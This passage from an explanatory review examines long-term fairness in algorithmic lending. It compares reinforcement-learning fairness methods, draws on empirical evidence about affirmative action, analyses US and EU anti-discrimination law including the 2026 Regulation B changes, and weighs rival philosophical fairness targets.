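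The weight on the fourth step needs careful tuning. In a test that compared the accuracy of decisions across groups, the measured gap drifted from the true gap when the weight was too low. When the weight was too high, the bank approved so many people that the true gap was larger than at any other setting.

The results were weaker in a simulation of a preparatory course for a Brazilian school exam, where the aim was to equalise the share of each group able to pass. Of the tests, this one is closest to the goal of equal features, because it compares the groups' condition rather than the decisions they receive. PPO ended with a gap of 0.15, SELLF and the fully informed A-PPO both reached 0.12, and no algorithm came below 0.05. The researchers explain that students' starting positions and outside changes mattered more than admission to the course. Missing data was not the main obstacle here,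 since A-PPO did no better than SELLF despite having full information.

SELLF also has to learn by making real decisions. The researchers acknowledge that this may not be feasible where decisions have serious consequences, and they leave for future work a version that learns from historical records.

### What happened when employers had to hire differently

The simulations assume how people respond to decisions, so evidence from actual policies is valuable even when it is indirect. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, which required larger U.S. federal contractors to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. The requirement ended when a firm stopped being a contractor. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

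Contractors may differ from other firms in many ways, so Miller used an *event study*, which follows the same workplaces before and after a change. He had yearly staffing records from 1978 to 2004, and his main sample contains 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later lost that status. He compared them with workplaces that never had a federal contract. He assumed that the timing of contracts depends mainly on what the government is buying. In support of this, the Black share of employees at future contractors followed no unusual trend before their first contract.

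The share of Black employees averaged 13.5% before the first contract. It then began to rise, and five years later it was about 0.8 percentage points higher. In a workplace of 170 people, the average in this sample, that is one or two additional Black employees. The share rose another 0.8 points in the five years after the rule stopped applying, and the effect was still visible more than a decade later.

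Miller found no sign that firms continued because they expected to become contractors again. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never held one, and the effect lasted equally well whether or not they later won another. Earlier work by Kurtulus had found an increase of less than 0.1 points that soon faded. Miller argues that such studies underestimated the rule's effect because they compared current contractors with all other firms, including former contractors that the rule still affected.

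The study supports Hu and Chen's prediction that a temporary rule can have a lasting effect, but not the mechanism in their model. In the model, the rule improves a group's reputation, which makes education cheaper for its next generation. Miller's rule applied to one employer at a time, so it should have had little effect on how much workers in the wider market invested in their skills. He suggests that employers instead complied by investing in better ways of judging candidates, such as job tests, trained recruiters and links with schools, and kept using them afterwards. He also presents other explanations that his data can't rule out, including changed beliefs about Black workers and employees' preference for colleagues of their own race.

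In the simulations, decisions generally change the applicants, but Miller's explanation is that the rule changed the employers, who learned to judge candidates better. If that is right, the simulations leave out an important kind of feedback. The random approvals in SELLF work similarly, because an institution that has to accept more people from a group learns more about them. A fairness rule could then have lasting benefits even if nobody's score changed.

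This evidence is a limited test of the simulations. Miller measured who had jobs, not whether the groups' qualifications became more alike. Employment also differs from credit, because a worker who performs badly may lose the job, but a borrower who defaults is also left with a debt and a damaged credit record. The study therefore can't show whether a default lowers a borrower's credit score by 150 points or 14, which can determine whether generous lending helps. The pattern also may not hold for all employers. According to Miller, research on court-ordered hiring quotas in police forces found that the gains lasted after the quotas ended but did not continue to grow.

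### Two kinds of discrimination in American law

Even a bank with perfect data could not use every policy in these papers, because many of the policies treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. American law calls this *disparate treatment* when the groups are based on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. For example, if the cut-off is 700 for group A and 650 for group B, an applicant with a score of 650 would receive a loan in group B but not in group A.

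*Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that appears neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient business justification. The single cut-off at 700 could lead to a disparate impact claim because it approves far fewer people in group B. The bank might defend the cut-off by showing that loans to people with lower scores lose money.

The two kinds of liability can place conflicting demands on a lender, since a group-blind rule often can't remove the effect of unequal starting positions. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes a lawsuit based on this conflict. The association argues that the rule pushes its members towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

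The main federal statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age in any aspect of a credit transaction. But it also allows *special purpose credit programmes*, which extend credit to an economically disadvantaged class or meet special social needs. In the past, a bank could adopt a written plan under such a programme to lend to members of a disadvantaged racial group who would otherwise be refused. This was the clearest legal route to the group-conscious lending that many of the simulation studies recommend.

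### The changes of 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer credit, has largely closed that route. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on 22 April 2026 made three changes to Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice.

- The Act no longer covers disparate impact, in the regulator's view.
- The ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate.
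- Special purpose credit programmes may not select people by race, colour, national origin or sex.

According to the CFPB's summary, the third change applies to creditors in general. Other accounts, including American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, describe it as a ban that applies to for-profit companies. Lenders can still offer programmes based on other characteristics, such as low income, but for-profit lenders must meet additional requirements.

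The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but its future is uncertain. National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in Washington in May. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts development association filed another on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them together with the Legal Defense Fund. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing law but has never decided whether the credit statute allows them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

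States add to the uncertainty, because a national lender may face federal pressure to end a programme that some states want it to keep. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). In November, a group of states wrote to the bank Wells Fargo to oppose a federal investigation of its programmes to increase home ownership among households of colour. *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) presents the investigation as part of a wider federal retreat from race-conscious remedies.

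### The ruling on university admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina broke the law by considering applicants' race in admissions. The Court objected that the universities' aims were too vague for judges to measure, that giving places to some applicants took them from others, and that the programmes had no logical end point.

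The ruling does not directly govern a private bank's loans. It applied the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and a civil rights statute that binds institutions with federal funding. But other federal laws prohibit racial discrimination by private lenders, and judges may apply similar reasoning to those laws.

A policy that aims for equal feature distributions would avoid one of the Court's objections, because it has a measurable goal and could stop once the distributions match. But the Court also rejected racial balance as an aim in itself, and a judge might see equal score distributions across racial groups as a form of it. The Court was more open to measures that remedy specific, identified cases of illegal discrimination. Most of the simulations assume a general disadvantage in society, which would not qualify.

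### Rules in the European Union

European law has both concepts, which it calls direct and indirect discrimination. Directives on race and sex cover services available to the public, including loans. A neutral rule that disadvantages a group is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives also allow limited "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages. In employment cases about sex, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted a preference between equally qualified candidates if the employer considers each case individually, but has rejected an automatic preference for less qualified candidates. Separate credit cut-offs look more like the preference the court rejected.

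The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose national rules apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using sensitive data such as racial or ethnic origin to assess creditworthiness for consumer loans. A policy that takes an applicant's race as an input is therefore very hard to use. Sex is not in this category, but the ban on sex discrimination still applies.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires their providers to examine training data for bias and permits them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data to detect and correct it. That permission could help with training a group-blind model, but not with using race in individual decisions. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

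### Methods that a lender could use

The table shows how these rules would apply to a for-profit lender in the United States when the groups are based on race or sex. No court has ruled on these algorithms, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Method | Role of group membership | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs or separate loan terms | Determines the rule for each applicant | Unlawful |
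| SELLF as published | An input to the policy | Unlawful |
| Action massaging or a two-group fairness shield on real applicants | Determines which decisions change | Unlawful |
| DeepLF without group as an input | Used only in training | Uncertain |
| Lending to investment candidates in all groups | None | Lawful |
| Advice for all refused applicants | None when the bank offers it | Lawful |

Action massaging is a problem even if the policy is group-blind, because the swaps depend on the applicant's group. A bank could avoid this by training with swaps in a simulator and deploying a group-blind policy without them, but it would lose whatever short-term fairness came from the swaps.

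Training is the hardest case. A lender that chooses a group-blind model because of its effects on racial groups treats every applicant by the same rule, but its reason for choosing that rule is partly racial. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion test because of their racial pattern. The Court held that an employer may do this only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A lender will find that defence harder to use if federal credit law no longer recognises disparate impact, although housing and state law may still allow it. Choosing among models before anyone has applied may also be easier to defend than cancelling results that people have already earned.

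Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, except for purposes such as monitoring mortgage lending. For a car loan or a credit card, the lender would usually have to estimate each applicant's race or sex before it could train a model to narrow the gap between groups.

The clearly lawful options can be ineffective. In the running example, lending to everyone with a score of 650 or above would widen the gap in average scores in the first round almost as much as the cut-off at 700 does.

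### Advice instead of a new decision rule

A bank could keep its lending rule unchanged and help refused applicants qualify. The field of *algorithmic recourse* studies such help, usually by searching for the smallest change in a person's features that would reverse a refusal.

Recourse can narrow a gap without treating the groups differently, because it goes to the people the bank turns down. In the running example, the bank refuses 80 of group B's 100 members and only 40 of group A's. If advice raised every refused applicant's score by 10 points, group B's average would rise by 8 points and group A's by 4. But the bank's loans widen the gap by 21 points in the same round. To cancel that, the advice would have to add 52.5 points per refused applicant, as much as a good borrower can expect to gain from a loan.

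Gumucio and Zhang developed a method of this kind called SCARF. It keeps an existing decision model, which does not use group membership, and trains a second network to plan a series of changes to each person's features. The plans must fit within a budget for the whole population. The training objective combines the difference in approval rates at each step, the distance between the groups' feature distributions, and a term that rewards favourable decisions for everyone.

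Gumucio and Zhang also prove that, under certain assumptions, spreading the budget over time is at least as good as saving all of it for the last step. One assumption is that each additional unit of help does less good than the one before. The result doesn't identify the best schedule, and they don't present SCARF as the best.

SCARF was tested on synthetic data and on Taiwanese credit records extended by simulation, with 200 people in each of 30 runs. On the synthetic data, SCARF reduced the feature gap over time. A model trained for demographic parity was fairer at first, but its feature gap grew rapidly. By the end, SCARF was almost as fair as that model in the short term. On the Taiwanese data, SCARF had a smaller feature gap than most of the competing methods. Larger budgets generally reduced both the feature gap and the short-term fairness gap by the later steps.

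SCARF averaged 0.86 accuracy on the synthetic data, compared with 0.84 for a method that changes the decision model so that refused applicants in each group have an equal chance to improve. The small difference fits the argument that leaving the model alone preserves its accuracy.

These results provide little evidence about whether advice works. The simulation applies each planned change directly to a person's features, as if everyone followed the plan and it always succeeded. The test also uses the same simulator as the training, a weakness it shares with the tests of DeepLF. The only features in the credit data are a person's credit limit and two recent payments. A customer can pay more if they have the money, but the bank sets the credit limit.

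SCARF is also less neutral than advice offered to everyone. Its training objective depends on group membership, so it could learn to direct more of the budget to people whose features are typical of one group. If the advice costs money, as training or debt counselling does, a refused applicant in the other group could complain of receiving less. Outreach may be safer, because the narrower ban on discouragement no longer focuses on encouraging statements aimed at particular groups, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A bank could therefore advertise a free counselling service in neighbourhoods where many members of group B live, and accept anyone who comes.

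## Should fairness be defined by equal features at all?

A bank needs a reason to aim for equal scores, whether it does so by changing its lending rule or by offering advice. The moral case for this goal depends on four premises.

1. Features such as credit scores measure how qualified people are.
2. The gaps between groups come from past injustice.
3. The institution's decisions help to sustain those gaps.
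4. The institution can help to close them, and it ought to.

Hu and Zhang write that long-term fairness is about remedying past discrimination. Jabbari and Wang defend their condition on average scores as restorative justice and as *substantive equality of opportunity*. Formal equality of opportunity requires only that the bank treat people with the same score alike, while substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people have a fair chance of getting a good score.

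### What the scores measure

A credit score can be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose groups A and B are equally likely to repay, but members of group B more often rent their homes. If the scoring company ignores rent payments, group B's scores might be 30 points too low. If a bank closed this gap by lending to group B, that group would be more likely to repay than group A by the time their scores were equal. The right remedy is to correct the score, which would close the gap without any new loans. Someone who defines fairness by equal features can accept this and apply the definition to the corrected scores.

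The premise also fails entirely for some features. *Equal Improvability* (Guldogan et al., 2022) distinguishes three kinds of features. People can become better qualified by changing *improvable* features, such as salary. They can change *manipulable* features, such as the type of communication a loan applicant uses, without becoming better qualified, and they can't change *immutable* features, such as age. Equalising the type of communication applicants use would help nobody, so defining fairness by equal features makes moral sense only for improvable ones.

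### Injustice, choice and outside causes

A gap between groups is not necessarily unjust. In their survey, Tang and colleagues describe *responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism*, which takes equal shares as the default but allows departures that result from people's responsible choices. *Luck egalitarianism*, one version of this view, also calls for limiting inequalities caused by brute luck, such as being born into a poor family. A defender of equal features can reply that individual choices tend to average out in large groups, so a lasting gap between groups probably reflects different circumstances.

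In *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019) start from a similar view, assuming that a privileged group usually has better features because its circumstances make them easier to acquire. But they also allow for specialisation, in which groups willingly invest in different qualifications. If more of group A become nurses and more of group B become electricians, their features differ even if both jobs are equally good. Heidari and colleagues therefore treat separation between groups as a test for potential unfairness rather than a definition of it.

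Even when a gap is unjust, the bank may not be responsible for it. Tang and colleagues distinguish *corrective* justice, in which a wrongdoer makes up for harm to a victim, from *distributive* justice, which concerns how goods are shared among many people. Corrective justice gives the bank a duty only to people it has harmed, so a new bank would owe group B nothing. Distributive justice supports helping everyone in group B, but it doesn't explain why the bank should pay instead of the government.

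Hu and Zhang try to separate the bank's share of the gap from the rest. They call an effect *discriminatory* if it comes from the system's own past biased decisions, and *explainable* if it comes from outside factors that the system can't remove. To apply this distinction, they call a feature "irrelevant" if lenders may justifiably use it and only outside factors change it, and "relevant" otherwise. Their long-term measure leaves out any influence of group membership that passes through irrelevant features.

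The result depends on what the bank records. Suppose 20 points of the 30-point gap come from lower wages where group B lives, and 10 points come from earlier refusals. If wages are in the data as an irrelevant feature, the measure excludes those 20 points. If wages are missing, all 30 points look like a direct effect of group membership on scores, and the bank is held responsible for the whole gap. An explainable cause can also be unjust, for instance if local employers discriminate. The split is therefore more useful for identifying what the bank can change than for identifying what is unfair.

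The third premise is easier to support, at least in models where a refusal leaves a score unchanged. But even a bank that helps sustain a gap may be unable to close it if outside forces keep pushing the groups apart. Heidari and colleagues suggest that it may be better to make qualifications easier for disadvantaged people to obtain before the algorithm evaluates anyone. The definition also requires more than a duty to help would, since a bank could do everything we could reasonably ask of it and still count as unfair because the groups' scores differ.

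### Closing the gap from above

The distance between two groups can shrink because the weaker group rises or because the stronger one falls. In the running example, the distance starts at 30 points and would drop to 20 if 20 people in group B rose from 650 to 700. It would also drop to 20 if 20 people in group A fell from 700 to 650, although nobody would be better off.

Philosophers call this problem the *levelling-down objection*. If equality is good in itself, then harming the better off improves things in at least one respect, even when it helps no one. Derek Parfit pressed the objection against egalitarians, while Larry Temkin defended equality as one value among several. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down in practice. They blame "strict egalitarianism by default", meaning that most fairness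 measures record only differences between groups and not how well anyone is doing. For example, a hospital could equalise cancer detection rates by missing more cancers in the group for which its test works best.

Mittelstadt and colleagues are concerned with losses to the stronger group that aren't needed for the weaker group's gain, so refusing a good applicant from group A isn't always levelling down. A college with 150 places has to turn someone away to admit someone else, but a bank that can lend to everyone who qualifies does nothing for group B by refusing qualified applicants from group A. It also loses money that could have helped group B. In the running example, the 20 units the bank gives up to hold the gap at 30 points would cover the expected losses on loans to all 40 people at 650 in group B.

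Jabbari and Wang write that their condition requires the bank to invest in the group with the lower average. Their proof that fairness can be expensive contradicts this, because its fair policy meets a strict limit by refusing almost everyone in the better-off group.

The best reply to the objection is that relative position sometimes matters. If an employer hires only the ten applicants with the highest scores, a gain for group A reduces group B's chances, so lowering group A's scores does help group B. This doesn't apply to a lender without a fixed number of loans to give. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justifiable in practice, partly because developers don't collect the information needed to justify it. They add that it shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and can stigmatise them.

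Other theories of justice avoid this problem. *Prioritarianism* is the view that gains for the worst off matter more, and *sufficientarianism* is the view that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Neither gives any reason to welcome a fall from 700 to 650. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require a rate such as cancer detection to reach a set minimum in every group. A bank could adapt this to features by requiring at least 60% of each group to reach a score of 700 by a certain date. It would have to raise group B's scores and would gain nothing by holding group A back. However, the rule would allow a permanent gap once both groups had reached the minimum.

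Alternatively, the bank could keep equal features as its goal but promise to keep group A's average at least as high as under its ordinary lending rule. The gap would then grow from 30 points to at least 48 in the first round, so a bank that refuses to level down may have to accept a wider gap for some time.

### Equal groups and unequal people

Two groups can have the same distribution while people within them are treated very differently. Suppose half the members of each group are women. In group A, half of the men and half of the women score 700, and the rest score 600. In group B, every man scores 700 and every woman scores 600. The distance between the two groups' score distributions is zero, but a cut-off at 700 excludes every woman in group B.

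Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their comparison of averages allows *fairness gerrymandering*, in which equality between broad groups hides inequality between subgroups. As the example shows, comparing whole distributions doesn't prevent it either. The bank could compare every subgroup, but smaller samples make chance differences larger. Splitting each group into four subgroups of equal size would roughly double the average distance the bank measures between identical groups.

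The gap among applicants can also narrow without any change in people's scores. If the 40 people at 600 in group B stopped applying, the average score of the group's remaining applicants would be about 667, and the gap in averages would shrink from 30 points to about 3. An institution that discourages weak applicants from one group could therefore appear to be making progress.

Despite these objections, equal features are a reasonable goal where all four premises hold, and a large gap is a good reason to investigate even where they don't all hold. But equal features are neither necessary nor sufficient for treating people fairly, so the rival targets are worth considering.

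### Equal returns

The table applies equal features and four rival targets to the bank's first round with the single cut-off at 700.

| Target | What the bank compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal features | Average score after the round | 701.5 | 650.5 |
| Equal returns | Loans per person | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Equal effort | Average climb in rank needed to reach 700 | 12 percentage points | 48 percentage points |
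| Equal improvability | Share of refused applicants within 50 points of the cut-off | 50% | 50% |
| Equal gains | Average expected rise in score | 31.5 | 10.5 |

*Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces return parity, which limits the difference between the groups' expected total rewards. The designer chooses the reward, which could be the value of a loan to its recipient or a user's satisfaction with a recommendation.

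Groups can have equal returns without equal features. For example, a lottery would equalize returns if a loan were worth the same to everyone. Groups can also end up with equal features but unequal total returns. Suppose a bank approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B for ten rounds, after which the groups' scores match and their approval rates stay equal. Group B has still received four fewer loans per person on average, and return parity takes that loss into account.

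The two targets are nevertheless related. Chi and colleagues prove a limit on the gap in returns:

gap in returns ≤ (reward difference + policy difference + state difference) / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor. The first two terms reflect how differently the groups are rewarded in the same situation and how differently the policy treats them. The third is the distance between the states, such as credit scores, that the groups occupy over time, with early rounds weighted most. If the groups share one reward rule and one policy, only the third term remains, so keeping their scores close throughout the process keeps their returns close too. At a discount factor of 0.9, the division multiplies any remaining difference by 10. (Chi and colleagues leave this factor out when they simplify the formula.)

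They also show that equal returns can be impossible. In their example, one group starts in a state that gives a reward every round, the other starts in a state that gives none, and no decision can move anyone to a different state. Equal features are impossible there too, so switching to return parity doesn't help when decisions can't affect people's circumstances. On two sets of real recommendation data, where change was possible, a method that brought the groups' states together reduced the gap in returns without making the recommendations much worse.

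### Equal effort and equal chances to improve

Heidari and colleagues propose three measures based on how hard people must work for a better decision. The first compares the average reward that each group's members can get with a fixed amount of effort. The second compares the average effort they need for a fixed reward. The third compares the highest value of reward minus effort that members of each group can achieve.

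They measure effort by a person's rank within their own group, and assume that a score very few people in a group have ever reached is hard for its members to reach. In the running example, a person's rank is the share of their group with a lower score. Moving from 600 to 700 then means climbing 40 percentage points in group A and 80 in group B. Averaged over everyone, including those already at 700, the climb is 12 points in group A and 48 in group B.

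Groups with identical distributions always need equal effort by this measure, provided that the policy treats them alike. This may be too generous, since ranks would not reveal whether group B's members reached the same scores only by working second jobs. Gohar and colleagues similarly object that all effort-based definitions consider the effort people would need from now on and ignore the effort they have already made.

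The reverse does not hold, because equal effort is possible with unequal features. Suppose group B's distribution has the same shape as group A's but is 30 points lower, and the bank sets group B's cut-off 30 points lower. Members of both groups must climb the same amount in rank to get a loan, but the 30-point gap remains.

Whether a model is judged fair can depend on the measure used. Using records of school students, Heidari and colleagues found that one linear model was unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the reward they considered. They also simulated people who imitate a more successful person when the reward exceeds the effort. A weak fairness constraint made the groups' features less separate, but a strong one left them more separate by one measure than at the start. People who are approved more easily have less reason to improve, but they also become role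 models for others, and either effect can dominate.

*Equal improvability* looks only at refused applicants. It requires

P(could gain approval with effort of at most δ | refused)

to be the same in every group, where δ is the largest effort that the designer considers reasonable. With a cut-off of 700 and δ set at 50 points, half of the refused applicants in each of the bank's groups could gain approval. The bank therefore satisfies equal improvability perfectly, despite the gaps in scores and approval rates.

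This verdict depends on 50 points being equally hard to gain in both groups, which Heidari and colleagues would dispute. It also depends on calculating the shares among refused applicants only. As shares of each whole group, refused applicants within 50 points of the cut-off make up 20% and 40%. Guldogan and colleagues prove that any policy satisfying two of the three criteria (demographic parity and these two versions of improvability) also satisfies the third.

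An older criterion, *equal recourse*, compares the average effort that refused applicants in each group would need to be accepted, with no upper limit on that effort. A few people with extremely low scores can dominate the average. If one of the 20 people in group A who scored 600 had scored 300 instead, the group's average effort would rise from 75 points to 82.5, while the share within 50 points of the cut-off would still be half.

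Guldogan and colleagues chose equal improvability as their fairness criterion partly because they expected it to make the groups' feature distributions more similar. In simulations with four different starting points, it narrowed the gap between the distributions faster than demographic parity and the other criteria they tested. It also narrowed the gap in a second model of how people respond, where most of the other criteria widened it.

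The main simulation relies on unusual assumptions. Only refused applicants improve, whereas in most of the lending models a refusal changes nothing. Someone at distance z below the cut-off improves by 1/(z + 0.25)², so a person just below it can improve by almost 16 units, although the groups' averages start at most 1 unit apart. The result supports equal improvability where rejection motivates people who narrowly miss out, but it provides little evidence about borrowers whose scores improve only through repaid loans.

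### Equal gains in qualification

Lear and Zhang's target of equal average gains depends on a *qualification gain function*, which measures how much a person gains by moving from one state to another. The gains from successive steps must add up to the gain from the whole journey. Such a function can always be written as

gain = value of final state − value of starting state.

If both groups have the same average gain, the gap in average value at the end must equal the gap at the start.

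Lear and Zhang use the cube of the score in their experiments, reasoning that moving from advanced to expert takes more effort than moving from beginner to intermediate. Before rescaling, a step from 6 to 7 counts as a gain of 127, while a step from 1 to 2 counts as 7. On this scale, equal gains can narrow the gap in ordinary scores. If a person in group A moves from 6 to 7, someone in group B who starts at 2 has to reach about 5.1 for the same gain, so the difference between them falls from 4 to 1.9.

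Cubing is troubling because it gives the most weight to people who are already doing well, whereas a prioritarian would give the most weight to those who are worst off. A bank could satisfy the criterion by helping a few strong applicants in group B advance a little further while doing nothing for the many at the bottom.

To remove the starting gap, Lear and Zhang add an imaginary period before the first decision, in which everyone's qualifications come from the distribution of the whole population. They calculate what each person's qualification would have been as a member of group A and as a member of group B. The difference between the two average changes is the starting gap, and they add it to the difference in later gains. A policy must now offset the initial disadvantage to bring the total to zero. The calculation assumes that no factor influences both group membership and qualification.

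Lear and Zhang describe this criterion as a way to pursue equal distributions, but it guarantees only equal averages on the chosen scale. Suppose that scale is the cube of the score, everyone in group A scores 3, and in group B 41% score 4 and 59% score 1. The average cube is about 27 in both groups, which satisfies the criterion. But the average scores are 3 and about 2.2, and the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions is about 1.6.

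### Where the difference in gains comes from

Lear and Zhang divide the difference in gains into three parts. The *spurious* effect is the difference that would arise if the bank refused everyone. The *direct* effect comes from the immediate change each approval makes. The *indirect* effect arises because approvals move people to new states, where outside conditions may affect them differently.

Suppose that, in addition to the effects of loans, outside conditions raise every score in group A by 5 points a round and every score in group B by 2. With the cut-off at 700, the groups' gains in the first round differ by 24 points, of which 3 are spurious and 21 direct. The indirect effect is zero because no one's score has changed yet. It appears in later rounds if, for instance, outside conditions are more favorable for people with scores of 775 than for those at 700.

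The direct effect is linked to a short-term criterion called *benefit fairness*, which Lear and Zhang take from Plecko and Bareinboim (2023). It requires that people who would benefit equally from approval have the same chance of being approved, whatever their group. The benefit is the expected gain with approval minus the expected gain without it. In the running example, the benefit depends only on the score, so benefit fairness requires the bank to treat people with the same score alike, as the single cut-off does.

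Benefit fairness removes the direct effect if the groups contain the same proportions of people at each level of benefit. The bank's direct effect is 21 points because group A has three times as many people at 700. Lear and Zhang's conclusion that the two aims are incompatible when the groups differ in this way is slightly too strong. The bank could lend to everyone at 650, to one in 14 of those at 700 and to nobody at 600. This would treat equal benefits equally and raise both groups' averages by 3.75 points, but the bank would refuse nearly all of the best applicants.

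Lear and Zhang's analysis suggests that benefit fairness and equal features can support each other once the groups are similar, but early on, when the gap between the groups is large, benefit fairness can help preserve it.

### A test against a method that targets features

Lear and Zhang tested two algorithms in a version of the widely used lending simulator. PPO-C adds a penalty for unequal gains to ordinary PPO, and PPO-Cb adds a further penalty for unequal treatment of people with similar expected benefits. They compared both with PPO, A-PPO and F-PPO-L, the version of F-PPO without action massaging. Two of the three settings used repayment chances estimated from real loan data, and in both the weaker group started with lower scores. In the third, the groups started with equal scores, but outside conditions were more likely to lower group B's.

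Both new algorithms left a smaller difference in gains than the other three, as expected, since only they were trained to reduce it. PPO-C earned about as much as its competitors, while PPO-Cb usually earned less. A stronger penalty for benefit unfairness also reduced the direct effect, as the theory predicts. Training changed the direct effect much more than the indirect one, which suggests that delayed effects are harder for a policy to control.

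The version that includes the starting gap gave a more surprising result. In both settings based on real repayment data, PPO-C and PPO-Cb left a smaller 1-Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores than F-PPO-L, even though F-PPO-L is trained to reduce that distance. This is probably because their penalty is based on each decision's estimated effect on all future gains, while F-PPO-L accounts for only one step ahead. The cubic scale may also have helped, because it requires larger rises in score from the group that starts behind.

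Lear and Zhang show the comparison only in charts that average several training runs, and they leave out the full F-PPO. Even so, the result weakens the case for training directly on the feature distance. A designer who wants equal features may get closer to them by rewarding long-run gains, and can then use the distance to check the outcome.
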